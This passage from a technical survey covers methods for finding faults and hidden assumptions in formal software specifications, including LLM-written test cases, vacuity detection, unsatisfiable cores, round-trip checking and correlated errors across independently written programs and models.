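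The ten faults found in the six systems do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many remain. The spec-testing proofs caught every planted fault, but the same team wrote both the faults and the proofs. Mutation missed a faulty sorting specification that the team had paired with a correct program. Changing one operator seldom adds a condition that somebody forgot to write.

The work took a reasonable amount of time for systems this important. Checking the mutants of QBFT's attacker took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, and investigating a surviving mutant took the researchers between tens of minutes and a few hours. They were not experts in the systems and spent most of their time learning what each specification was for.

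Other tools alter the program instead and check whether the altered version fails to meet the specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) does this for Dafny, and Certora's *Gambit* does it for smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. Both rely on the existing program as a guide to what people want. If the program and its specification share a misunderstanding, every altered version may fail the check as expected, and the tool will report no problem. De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence applies here too.

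### Test cases from a language model

A more independent check starts from the requirement in ordinary language. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to write test cases for specifications in Alloy, a language for describing how things are related. They had a reference answer for each requirement and thousands of wrong attempts to formalise the same requirements, which a teaching website had stored over years of student practice.

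One requirement is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The most common wrong attempt means that no professor is enrolled in a course. It correctly accepts a case with an enrolled student and rejects one with an enrolled professor who is not a student. But a professor in this model can also be a student, so a test with an enrolled person who is both would expose the fault.

For 43 requirements, GPT-5 wrote three cases that a right specification should accept and three that it should reject. Of these 258 cases, 247 (96 per cent) ran and agreed with the reference answer. Cunha and Macedo then varied the number of cases and measured how many of the students' wrong specifications passed every test:

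| Test cases per requirement | Requirements for which every case was valid | Average share of wrong specifications missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 38.1% |
| 4 | 34 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 36 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 35 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 35 | 6.4% |

With ten cases, the detection rate was about 94 per cent, measured on mistakes that people really made. This is the best evidence so far that a handful of examples can find most faults in a small specification. However, the ten cases caught every wrong attempt for only five of the requirements.

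The figure also makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out every requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid case. Over three runs with six cases per requirement, 14 cases contradicted the reference answer, and nine of them concerned a single requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but in the reference answer it means professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake, and this requirement had more distinct wrong attempts than any other in its exercise.

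An auditor of a new specification has no reference answer to filter out such cases. If whoever wrote the specification misread "colleagues" and the model that writes the tests misreads it in the same way, the specification will pass the tests despite the mistake. A person therefore has to judge the cases, but they are short, and one in which a professor teaches another professor makes the question about "colleagues" clear.

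### How counterexample finders search

Proof assistants come with tools that look for test cases automatically. QuickChick, for Rocq, and Plausible, for Lean, generate random values and evaluate a statement on them. If the statement is false for some values, they try to simplify the failing case before showing it. Nitpick, for Isabelle, limits the size of the structures involved, translates the statement into a Boolean satisfiability problem, and passes it to a solver. Alloy's analysis works in much the same way.

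Random search can reach large values but may miss rare ones, as when the random lists contained no repeated numbers. A search like Nitpick's misses few cases within its size limit but gives no information about larger ones. A small limit may often be enough. Cunha and Macedo found by brute force that, for most of their requirements, two cases to accept and two to reject, with at most three things of each kind, would have caught every wrong specification. But choosing those four cases required knowing the wrong specifications in advance.

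A finder looks for a case that makes a claim false, so the auditor has to state a claim. A useful one is that the specification never accepts two different outputs for the same input. If the specification requires only that the output be ascending, a finder will soon return a pair such as [ ] and [1]. The full specification of sorting numbers allows no such pair. For sorting people by age, a search through short lists would return two outputs that differ only in the order of two forty-year-olds. The auditor would not have to think of that case herself, but she would still have to decide whether it matters. For listing the elements that two lists have in common, the finder would return [4,5] and [5,4], and most users would be happy with either.

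### Benchmarks for specifications that models write

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) combines proof, tests and random search to score language models. The benchmark has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a description, a reference specification and a set of tests, typically 5 correct cases and 12 incorrect ones. A model writes a specification from the description. The evaluation then checks whether everything the model's specification accepts also satisfies the reference, and vice versa. It first attempts a proof, then runs the tests, and uses Plausible for random search where quantifiers remain. A counterexample proves that the two specifications differ. If there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, the result is only that they *might* agree.

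(Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it rejects what is wrong and complete if it accepts what is right. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

The benchmark also scores *preconditions*, which state what the program may assume about its inputs. In one task, the program removes the element at position *k* of a list, counting from 0, so *k* must be smaller than the list's length. A model might instead write "smaller than the length minus one". The guarantee would then depend on the assumption that nobody removes the last element, which is easy to miss but is exposed by a test that removes that element.

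The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that passed in both directions at the first attempt for 52.3 per cent of the tasks. This result is weak evidence of how well 2026 models perform.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires proofs, a stricter standard than tests. In each of its 161 tasks, a model must prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by people, then write a program and prove it correct. The best systems in the trials completed all of these steps for one task.

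A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed up to 59 tasks. The difficulty of the proofs was seldom the obstacle. In 66 cases in its first run, the Claude agent argued that no proof was possible because the reference was wrong.

In the final count, 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. Thakur and colleagues reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. These problems remained even though the exercises were small and the annotators had set out to avoid loopholes, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work. For the 80 tasks with sound references, the three agents together proved 68 of their own specifications equivalent to the reference.

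The audit also gives a rough measure of how well random search finds faults. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, which used property-based testing (the method of QuickChick and Plausible), flagged 18 of CLEVER's entries as defective. If the 80 faults are real, that search detected fewer than a quarter of them. The agents, which could read the description and reason about it, found far more, although nobody has measured how many they missed.

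Even a proof of equivalence can mislead, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. An unsatisfiable specification therefore passes if the reference is also unsatisfiable. For 13 further tasks, the description had two defensible readings, and the agent chose a different one from the reference. Sosso and colleagues tried to address this by asking Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 tasks that it had not matched in its second run. It wrote 290 specifications, but the number of tasks matched in at least one run rose only from 62 to 67.

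## Tests of tools that expose hidden assumptions

A specification can pass every test on examples even though its guarantee depends on a condition its readers don't know about. Some of these conditions are in the formal text, perhaps in a file nobody opened, and software can in principle list all of those that a proof used. Others are facts about the world that nobody wrote down, and software can at most suggest what they might be.

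### Properties that hold because nothing happens

Suppose a device controls access to a shared printer, and its engineers want every request to be granted eventually. In temporal logic they write

G (request → F granted)

where G means "always" and F means "now or at some later time". They test this with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. If somebody forgot to connect the request line in the model, no request ever arrives and the model checker reports success. The property is vacuously true.

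*Vacuity detection* looks for such cases by replacing part of the formula and checking again. Replacing "granted" with "false" makes the formula require something impossible after every request, so it can hold only if there are no requests. If the new formula also passes, the grants made no difference to the first result. Replacing "request" with "true" makes the formula require grants to keep coming whatever happens.

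| Formula | Device that grants on request | Same device, request line unconnected | Device that grants every ten seconds regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (request → F granted) | holds | holds | holds |
| G (request → F false) | fails | holds | fails |
| G (true → F granted) | fails | fails | holds |

The other two replacements, "true" for "granted" and "false" for "request", produce formulas that hold in any system, so nobody needs to check them. The extra work is modest when each part of the formula occurs only once. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, cites a theorem that limits the computation for a full vacuity check to roughly that of checking the formula once, multiplied by the formula's length. The problem can become much harder when the same part occurs several times.

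Vacuity detection shows the engineer which part of the formula had no effect. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM described a tool that also produced an "interesting witness", a run in which, for example, a request does arrive and is granted. They reported that typically about 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

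That is a high rate of real faults for a check that takes so little effort, but it comes from one company's experience with new designs. Shoham Ben-David herself was more cautious in a later paper with Copty and colleagues, *Vacuity in practice*. It notes that engineers reportedly do not regard every vacuity as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results she does not care about. In the example of the device that grants every ten seconds, the check correctly finds that requests make no difference, but the engineers may have intended that. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, by Ben-David and Kupferman, proposes ordering the results by importance, since users find some very informative and others meaningless.

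*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers. It found no equivalent for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task. An empty test suite, for instance, passes for the same reason as the unconnected printer.

### Contradictory assumptions

Assumptions that contradict one another are worse, because anything can be proved from them. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny. A programmer specifies a search function, `Find`, without writing its body. Given a list, a number and two positions, `Find` is supposed to return a position strictly between the two that holds the number. The programmer then calls it to search the list [42, 43] for 47, with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between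 0 and 1, so `Find` cannot meet its specification. Dafny assumes that it does, and proves that the search finds 45.

The mistake is easy to make because the promise looks reasonable and works for most pairs of positions. Such mistakes typically occur in assumed specifications, which programmers often have to write for outside libraries or for code they have yet to write. No proof about the missing code will expose the contradiction.

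An old way to find contradictory assumptions is to check whether the verifier can prove the claim "false". *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System for Micro Air Vehicles* (2015) describes a check that inserts this claim after each assumption in a program. If the verifier can prove it, no execution gets past that point, possibly because the assumptions up to there contradict each other. Unreachable code gives the same result, so a person still has to find the cause. Several verifiers offer this check under the name *smoke testing*.

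### What a proof used

Proof assistants can identify exactly some of the assumptions a proof depends on. In Lean, `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name traces the proof through every lemma it uses and prints the axioms it relies on. For ordinary mathematics, the list usually contains at most three standard axioms. If the proof has a gap marked with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes an extra entry for it, even if the gap is in a lemma the proof uses only indirectly. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`.

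The listing is complete for axioms, but it leaves out conditions in the theorem itself. Suppose an AI system proves that a sorting program meets the "strictly ascending" specification by assuming that the input has no repeated numbers. The command will show this assumption if the system declared it as an axiom. But if the system wrote it as a condition of the theorem ("for every list without repeats ..."), the command will print nothing unusual, and the reader has to notice the condition in the statement. The listing won't show a faulty definition of "permutation" either. The command therefore shortens the reading that Pollack asks for, but doesn't replace it.

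Verifiers such as Dafny leave the proof to an SMT solver, so there is no chain of lemmas to trace. They can use an *unsatisfiable core* instead. To prove a goal, the verifier gives the solver the available facts and the negation of the goal. If these cannot all be true at once, the goal follows from the facts. The solver can also return a smaller set of these statements that still conflict, called the core.

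Suppose the facts are *x* > 3 and *y* < 10, and the goal is *x* > 0. The solver receives *x* > 3, *y* < 10 and the negated goal, *x* ≤ 0. The first and last conflict, so they form a core, and *y* < 10 is unnecessary for the proof. If *x* < 2 is also a fact, the solver may return the core *x* > 3 and *x* < 2, which conflict without the negated goal. A core that leaves out the negated goal means that the facts contradict each other, as in the `Find` example.

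Tomb and Joshi work out what it means when various parts of a program are missing from the core:

- If a goal is missing, its proof is vacuous.
- If an assumption is missing, the proof did not need it.
- If a line of program code is missing, either the specification does not constrain it or the program can never reach it.

Dafny has offered warnings based on this analysis since version 4.4. They appear in the editor next to the relevant line. In early trials, the analysis added about 30 per cent to verification time (Dafny, 2023).

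A warning about an unneeded assumption can reveal that the rest of the specification is too weak. One of Dafny's examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The search works only on a sorted list, so the programmer requires one, but Dafny warns that the proof never used this requirement. The programmer specified nothing about the answer, so Dafny proved only that the program never reads outside the list, which is true for unsorted lists too.

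*Inductive validity cores* apply the same idea to controllers and other systems that run indefinitely in steps. To prove that such a system always stays safe, a tool shows that it starts safe and that each step preserves safety. In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) compute a set of model parts that is enough for this proof, and try to make it minimal, so that removing any part would break the proof. They built the method into the model checker JKind and suggest using the cores to find axioms that constrain the model too much and properties that constrain it too little.

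A core tells an auditor which assumptions to check. If all of them are true of the real system, the guarantee holds, even if assumptions outside the core are false. But there can be several minimal cores. If either of two sensors is enough to show that a door is shut, one core may contain only the assumption about the first sensor, and another only the assumption about the second. A core therefore shows only which assumptions one proof needed, and other proofs may need different ones.

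### How well the warnings work

Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, tested how closely such warnings agree with human judgement. Their tool colours a Dafny program in the editor. Red marks parts that no proof used, and yellow marks parts that helped only with side checks, such as keeping positions inside a list. They ran it on 252 verified programs that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had written and whose specifications people had labelled by hand. Because solvers often return cores with unnecessary facts in them, ProofPulse can also remove facts one at a time and test whether the rest still conflict. With that option on, the results were:

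| Part of the specification | Flaw according to the human labels | Flawed cases flagged | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Unnecessary | 98 of 98 | 6 of 69 |
| Loop invariants (statements that hold on every pass through a loop) | Weak | 13 of 23 | 0 of 77 |
| Postconditions | Weak | 13 of 34 | 0 of 184 |

Silva and colleagues report perfect recall for postconditions, but that figure counts the *strong* ones that the tool correctly left unflagged. An auditor is looking for the weak ones, and the tool flagged 38 per cent of those. Every postcondition it flagged in this test was weak.

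These misses are expected, because the tool can detect code that the specification does not cover but not a requirement that is missing from the specification. For example, a correct sorting program might be specified only as producing output in ascending order. The solver probably needs every comparison and every swap to prove this, so the tool counts the whole program as covered and does not reveal that the specification fails to require the output to keep the same elements.

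An unneeded precondition may also be worth keeping. In one ProofPulse example, a function that computes a cylinder's volume requires the radius not to be negative. The proof does not need this condition, because the square of a negative number is positive, but a caller who passes a negative radius has almost certainly made a mistake. ProofPulse marks the condition yellow. The tool also reports all lines containing "for every" as unused, even when the proof needs them, because the solver handles them outside the core.

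### Assumptions far from the code that needs them

Most verifiers and most tools based on cores check each part of a program separately, but a proof about one part can depend on an assumption made in another. For example, a function that looks up items in a list may rely on the list always being sorted. If the proof for the function that adds items contains an unproved assumption, the lookup proof depends on it too, even though the lookup function never calls the add function.

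*Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces these indirect links. The tool records which facts each proof used, joins the records for all parts of the program into one graph, and follows the graph back from a guarantee to every assumption behind it. Anything not yet proved appears in the graph as an assumption.

Their small example is a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It requires *n* to be at most 1,000 and guarantees the result *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Before the loop, where *i* is 0, somebody has written `assume i <= n`. The verifier accepts the program. The graph shows that the guarantee depends on this line, and that nothing depends on the limit of 1,000.

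The line amounts to assuming that *n* is not negative. If *n* is −5, the loop never runs and the program returns 0, but the formula gives 10. Someone reading the stated conditions would check the limit, which is irrelevant, without noticing this assumption. The assumption was already in the formal text, and a tool could find it without using any facts about sums.

Brugger and colleagues built the analysis into Viper and Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, and tried it on programs including a verified Internet router. They report that it missed no dependencies and was precise enough to be useful. They also propose a progress score that reaches 100 per cent when the specifications constrain every statement and no proof relies on an assumption. Given the weak postconditions that ProofPulse missed, a project could probably score 100 per cent with a specification that leaves out something important.

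### Computing the conditions that a component needs

All these tools start from a successful proof. When a proof fails because an assumption is missing, other tools can work out what would repair it.

In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer proposed that a model checker describe exactly the environments in which a component is safe, instead of answering yes or no. This description is called the *weakest assumption* because it excludes only environments in which the component would be unsafe.

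Suppose a logging component writes to a file that its client opens and closes. After the client sends "save", the component waits a moment, writes, and reports "done". The component must never write to a closed file. With a client that may do anything, it fails. The tool marks every state in which the component has broken the rule, then works backwards and marks every state from which the component could break it without any further action by the client. A closed file with a save still waiting is such a state. The client can bring it about by sending "save" while the file is closed, or by closing the file before "done". The weakest assumption forbids those two actions and allows everything else. (If the starting state itself is marked, no client can make the component safe.)

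A programmer would probably think of the first prohibition unaided, but could easily miss the second. The tool finds both because the model contains everything needed to derive them. The same reasoning applied to Jackson's lift gives a condition on the brakes. If the car may stop up to a quarter of an inch above or below the floor, it must coast between 8 and 8.5 inches after the motor is switched off. No calculation will produce this condition if the model has the car stop at once, so somebody must first have included the coasting distance as a variable.

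### Counterstrategies

Missing assumptions also matter in *reactive synthesis*, in which software builds a system directly from a specification. A specification that no system can meet is called *unrealizable*. Researchers treat synthesis as a game in which, each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses its outputs in reply. If the system cannot win, the tool can compute a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which the environment satisfies all the stated assumptions and still forces the system to break its specification.

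Suppose a printer must eventually grant every request but must never grant one while it is jammed. The counterstrategy is to send one request and keep the printer jammed forever. An engineer who sees this will probably say that somebody always clears a jam, which is the missing assumption.

Tools can also propose the repair. Li, Dworkin and Seshia described how to do this in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011), and *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) takes a similar approach. The algorithm examines the counterstrategy, generates assumptions of a few simple forms that would rule it out, adds one, and repeats until some system can meet the specification. For the printer, at least three would work:

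- No request ever arrives.
- The printer never jams.
- However often the printer jams, it always becomes free again.

The algorithm cannot determine which of these assumptions is true. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for an assumption that restricts only the environment and is as weak as possible. This helps avoid unnecessary restrictions, and it eliminates "never jams", which implies the third assumption and is stronger. It doesn't decide between the other two, since neither implies the other. A vacuity check helps here, because the property about grants holds vacuously if no request ever arrives. An auditor would have to ask the people who run the office whether somebody actually clears the jams.

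Even a true assumption can cause trouble if the system can make it false. Synthesis tools usually look for a system that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) points out that a system can do this by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. For example, if the printer device also controls the paper feed, it can break an assumption by permanently jamming the printer, and then it no longer has to grant any requests. The paper's remedy is to require the environment to meet its assumptions only as long as the system does not prevent it from doing so, and to look for a system that meets its guarantees under that condition. An auditor can apply the same idea by asking, for each assumption, whether the system can affect it.

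These methods need a failure to start from. If engineers had written into the A320 model that the shock absorbers on both sides are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway, the proof would have succeeded and these methods would not have exposed the assumption. A tool that lists assumptions would have shown it, but someone would still have had to doubt it.

### Language models that suggest assumptions

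Language models can draw on general knowledge about printers, brakes and passwords that no formal model contains. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) uses them to examine programs that other language models have written. The tool gives the model the original request and the resulting code, and asks for every decision that the request did not require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. The programmer sees the decisions listed beside the code and can change any of them.

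One request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code makes three choices that the request didn't specify: it returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if there is none. Each choice is listed as a plain statement that the person who made the request can accept or reject. Checking each specification against another can reasonably stop at statements of this kind.

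Wu tested the tool on 180 deliberately vague or incomplete requests with a reference list of 676 assumptions. He scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tool's assumptions that match the list) and recall (the share of the list's assumptions that the tool found). He sorted assumptions into six broad categories, such as error handling, and counted a suggestion as a match if it shared a category with an assumption on the list. By this loose standard, a combination of two open models scored 0.816. When a match also had to describe the same decision, the score fell to 0.66.

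Even the stricter score may overstate the tool's performance. GPT-4o wrote all the reference lists, and people checked the lists for only 30 of the requests. The two checkers accepted nearly every assumption as genuine, but they did not search for assumptions that GPT-4o had missed. Recall against such a list measures how far one model's suggestions agree with another's. The combination of models also keeps at most one assumption from each category. For the request about two numbers, it could report the choice of the first pair or the empty list, but not both, because Wu classes both as error handling.

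Results were worst for assumptions about security, where omissions could do the most harm. The benchmark contains only five of these, and no open model scored above 0.533 on them, even by the lenient count. Sometimes the models invented a security assumption, such as that login tokens expire after an hour when the code had no expiry, and an auditor who trusted it would be worse off than one with no list.

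*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) looks for hidden assumptions in requirements before anyone has written code. It defines a hidden assumption as anything a competent software architect would have to assume to build the system correctly but that the requirement doesn't state. This is close to what an auditor wants. The tool first picks out words that look vague, then asks a language model what assumptions lie behind each one, and offers the analyst several more precise versions, such as "within 200 milliseconds" for "quickly".

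That is useful, but it is a narrower task than the definition sets. Singh and colleagues distinguish hidden assumptions from vague wording because nothing in the text indicates a hidden assumption. For example, the requirement that a handbrake release when engine speed rises contains no vague word, yet it hides an assumption about the air conditioning. The tool scored an F1 of 0.79 on 312 requirements, against 0.46 for a list of vague keywords. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that these requirements were annotated manually and in another that a language model annotated them, so it is unclear whether the score measures agreement with people.

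Neither score measures the detection rate for facts that everybody had overlooked. A fairer test would start with a verified system whose assumptions engineers have carefully documented, delete some that the proof needs, and count how many a model restores from the remaining text. The deleted assumptions would be known to matter, but the test would still provide little evidence about how well the model finds assumptions that the engineers never noticed.

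## Tests of translating back and formalising twice

Only a person can check the hidden assumptions that a language model suggests, but two other methods that use language models leave the final check to a solver. In *round-trip checking*, a model formalises a request, translates the formula back into ordinary language and formalises that translation. The solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *double formalisation*, two models (or one model, twice) formalise the same request separately, and the solver looks for an input on which the results differ. Neither method needs a reference specification, so an auditor can use both on a new system. With either method, the auditor takes agreement as evidence that the formalisation is correct, but this evidence is weaker the more often both versions contain the same error.

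### Round-trip checking

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried round-trip checking on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's parks and wildlife code. Each rule went through three steps:

1. A language model formalises the rule.
2. A fresh call to the model, which sees the formula but not the rule, puts the formula into English.
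3. Another fresh call formalises that English.

An SMT solver then looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the rule passes. Pass rates ranged from 44.7 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 on traffic rules, to 67.1 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on wildlife rules. When a rule failed, a model labelled one step as faulty and the system repeated the work from there, up to three times. In the best arrangement, this raised pass rates to 91 per cent for traffic and 95 per cent for wildlife.

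The solver shows only that the formulas differ, so finding the faulty step takes judgement. GPT-5.2 initially attributed 84 per cent of the traffic-rule failures to step 1. The share fell to 9 per cent when the researchers stopped telling it to examine the steps in order.

To test whether passing the check indicated a faithful formalisation, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalisations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Four had a detail wrong, such as a bound or an exception's scope, and 21 were faithful. The check had flagged three of the four and eight of the 21, which suggests that most of its alarms are false. The sample is too small to establish a detection rate.

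The check can also miss errors in step 1, because the original rule is used only there. If steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, the last formula will be equivalent to the first, even if the first misstates the rule. Suppose the model formalises a request for sorting as "ascending" and omits the condition about the elements. Step 2 gives "the output is in ascending order", step 3 turns that back into the same formula, and the specification passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses a condition dropped in this way. As models get better at steps 2 and 3, a pass will be weaker evidence that step 1 was correct.

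A failure can still be informative, because a rule that is hard to formalise may cause errors at any step. The rules that no repair could fix typically had nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depended on another quantity, or ideas missing from the formal vocabulary. An auditor could reasonably read such rules first.

The English from step 2 is probably more useful to an auditor than the verdict. Someone who asked for sorting and reads only "the output is in ascending order" may notice what is missing. *FMC* (2025), which formalises competition mathematics, uses a language model to compare the original problem with the translation back. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar tool, Claimcheck, for verified Dafny lemmas, and warns that round trips do not always reliably show whether the first translation was right. No solver can decide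 whether two English texts mean the same thing, so these comparisons depend on how accurately the model interprets them.

Some round trips test even less. *ITPEval* (2026) translates theorems through four proof assistants and back, but checks only that the formal statements are well formed, so it can miss a change in meaning.

### Comparing code, comments and annotations

*Clover* (2023) compares a program, its formal annotations, and its docstring, which describes in English what the program does. It accepts them only if every pair is consistent. To check the program against the annotations, Clover first uses Dafny to prove that the program meets them. A language model given only the annotations then writes a new program, and Clover compares the new program's behaviour with the original's.

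This second test looks for annotations that are too weak. If they require only ascending output, the model might write a program that returns the empty list, and the mismatch would expose the fault. But it might also write an ordinary sorting program, because ascending output suggests sorting, and the weak annotations would then pass.

The docstring can connect the formal text to what people want if a person wrote it or has read it carefully. If one model misreads a request and writes the docstring and both texts compared with it from that misreading, every comparison can still succeed.

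### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Double formalisation goes back to the request each time, which avoids the blind spot of the round trip. If two versions take "remove duplicates" differently, the solver can return the list [1,1], for which one requires [1] and the other the empty list. The user then has to answer only one question, what [1,1] should become, and needn't read either formula. (Amazon formalises written policies redundantly for a similar purpose.)

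If the two versions agree, the user gets no question. Suppose two formalisers each get 100 of every 1,000 requests wrong, and assume for simplicity that two wrong versions of the same request always match. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on an average of 10 requests in 1,000, and the user is not asked about those. If instead both misread the same 80 requests, and each makes another 20 errors on requests the other gets right, their individual error rates are unchanged, but the user is not asked about 80 misread requests.

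| Out of 1,000 requests | Independent errors | 80 shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| One wrong, so the versions differ | 180 | 40 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 10 | 80 |
| Versions agree | 820 | 960 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

When formalisers share misreadings, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An auditor who sees only the 960 agreements can't tell that anything is wrong, because two formalisers with independent errors at a rate of 2 per cent would agree on about 961 requests. Fewer than one of those 961 agreements would be wrong, and an agreement is about 200 times as likely to be wrong when the misreadings are shared. Adding a third formaliser doesn't help if it misreads the same 80 requests. To find those errors, the auditor needs a source of answers that doesn't share the misreading,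 such as the user.

### Whether separate versions fail separately

Engineers met this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several separately written programs run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

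The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are their failure rates and they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability that two or more programs fail together is 1 minus P₀ minus the probability of exactly one failure. With the observed failure rates, this gives about 127 expected joint failures in a million tests, but there were 1,255. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

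Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the wording of the specification had caused the shared mistakes, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

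The experiment covered one small problem. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

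Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. These 48 programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different agents.

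Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, because two programs that are right can outvote one that is wrong. The worst group failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But when two of the three programs make the same mistake, the group's answer is wrong too.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 12 language models and 224 programming problems. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, one shared failure is expected by chance (6 × 5 ÷ 30). On average, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 72 per cent on edge cases. Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but shared failures harm users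 whatever the cause. Voting among three or five programs improved results by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, while combining different models helped somewhat.

The nearest comparison for people who formalise written rules may be a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of this agreement is inevitable because multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

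It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In the 2025 data, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

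### Contrapuntal languages

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured shared errors in specifications directly and tried to reduce them. One of their tasks asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1, counting from 0. Of 30 specifications that the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote, only five were right and eight shared a fault that accepts −1 as an answer for any list, so a vote for the most common meaning picks the faulty one.

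To fix this, they have the model formalise the task in two artificial languages that divide the same ideas differently. The model first writes ten ordinary specifications, called seeds, some of which may be wrong. A program cuts every seed into fragments in two ways, and each way produces the vocabulary of one language. For sorting, the first language might have the fragments "ascending and ___" and "same elements". The second might have "___ and ___", "ascending" and "same elements". The full specification then has two pieces in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't copy its structure across by swapping words. A solver ensures that both languages can express every seed and that no seed has the same shape in both.

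The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The method keeps only those that a solver proves equivalent to at least one specification in the other language.

Dai and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, and on harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without extended reasoning, and allowed each method 30 responses per task. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference outputs and rejected at least one wrong output from every faulty program in the test set. The figures for correctness below are averages over the three model settings:

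| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip checking | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Most common meaning | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

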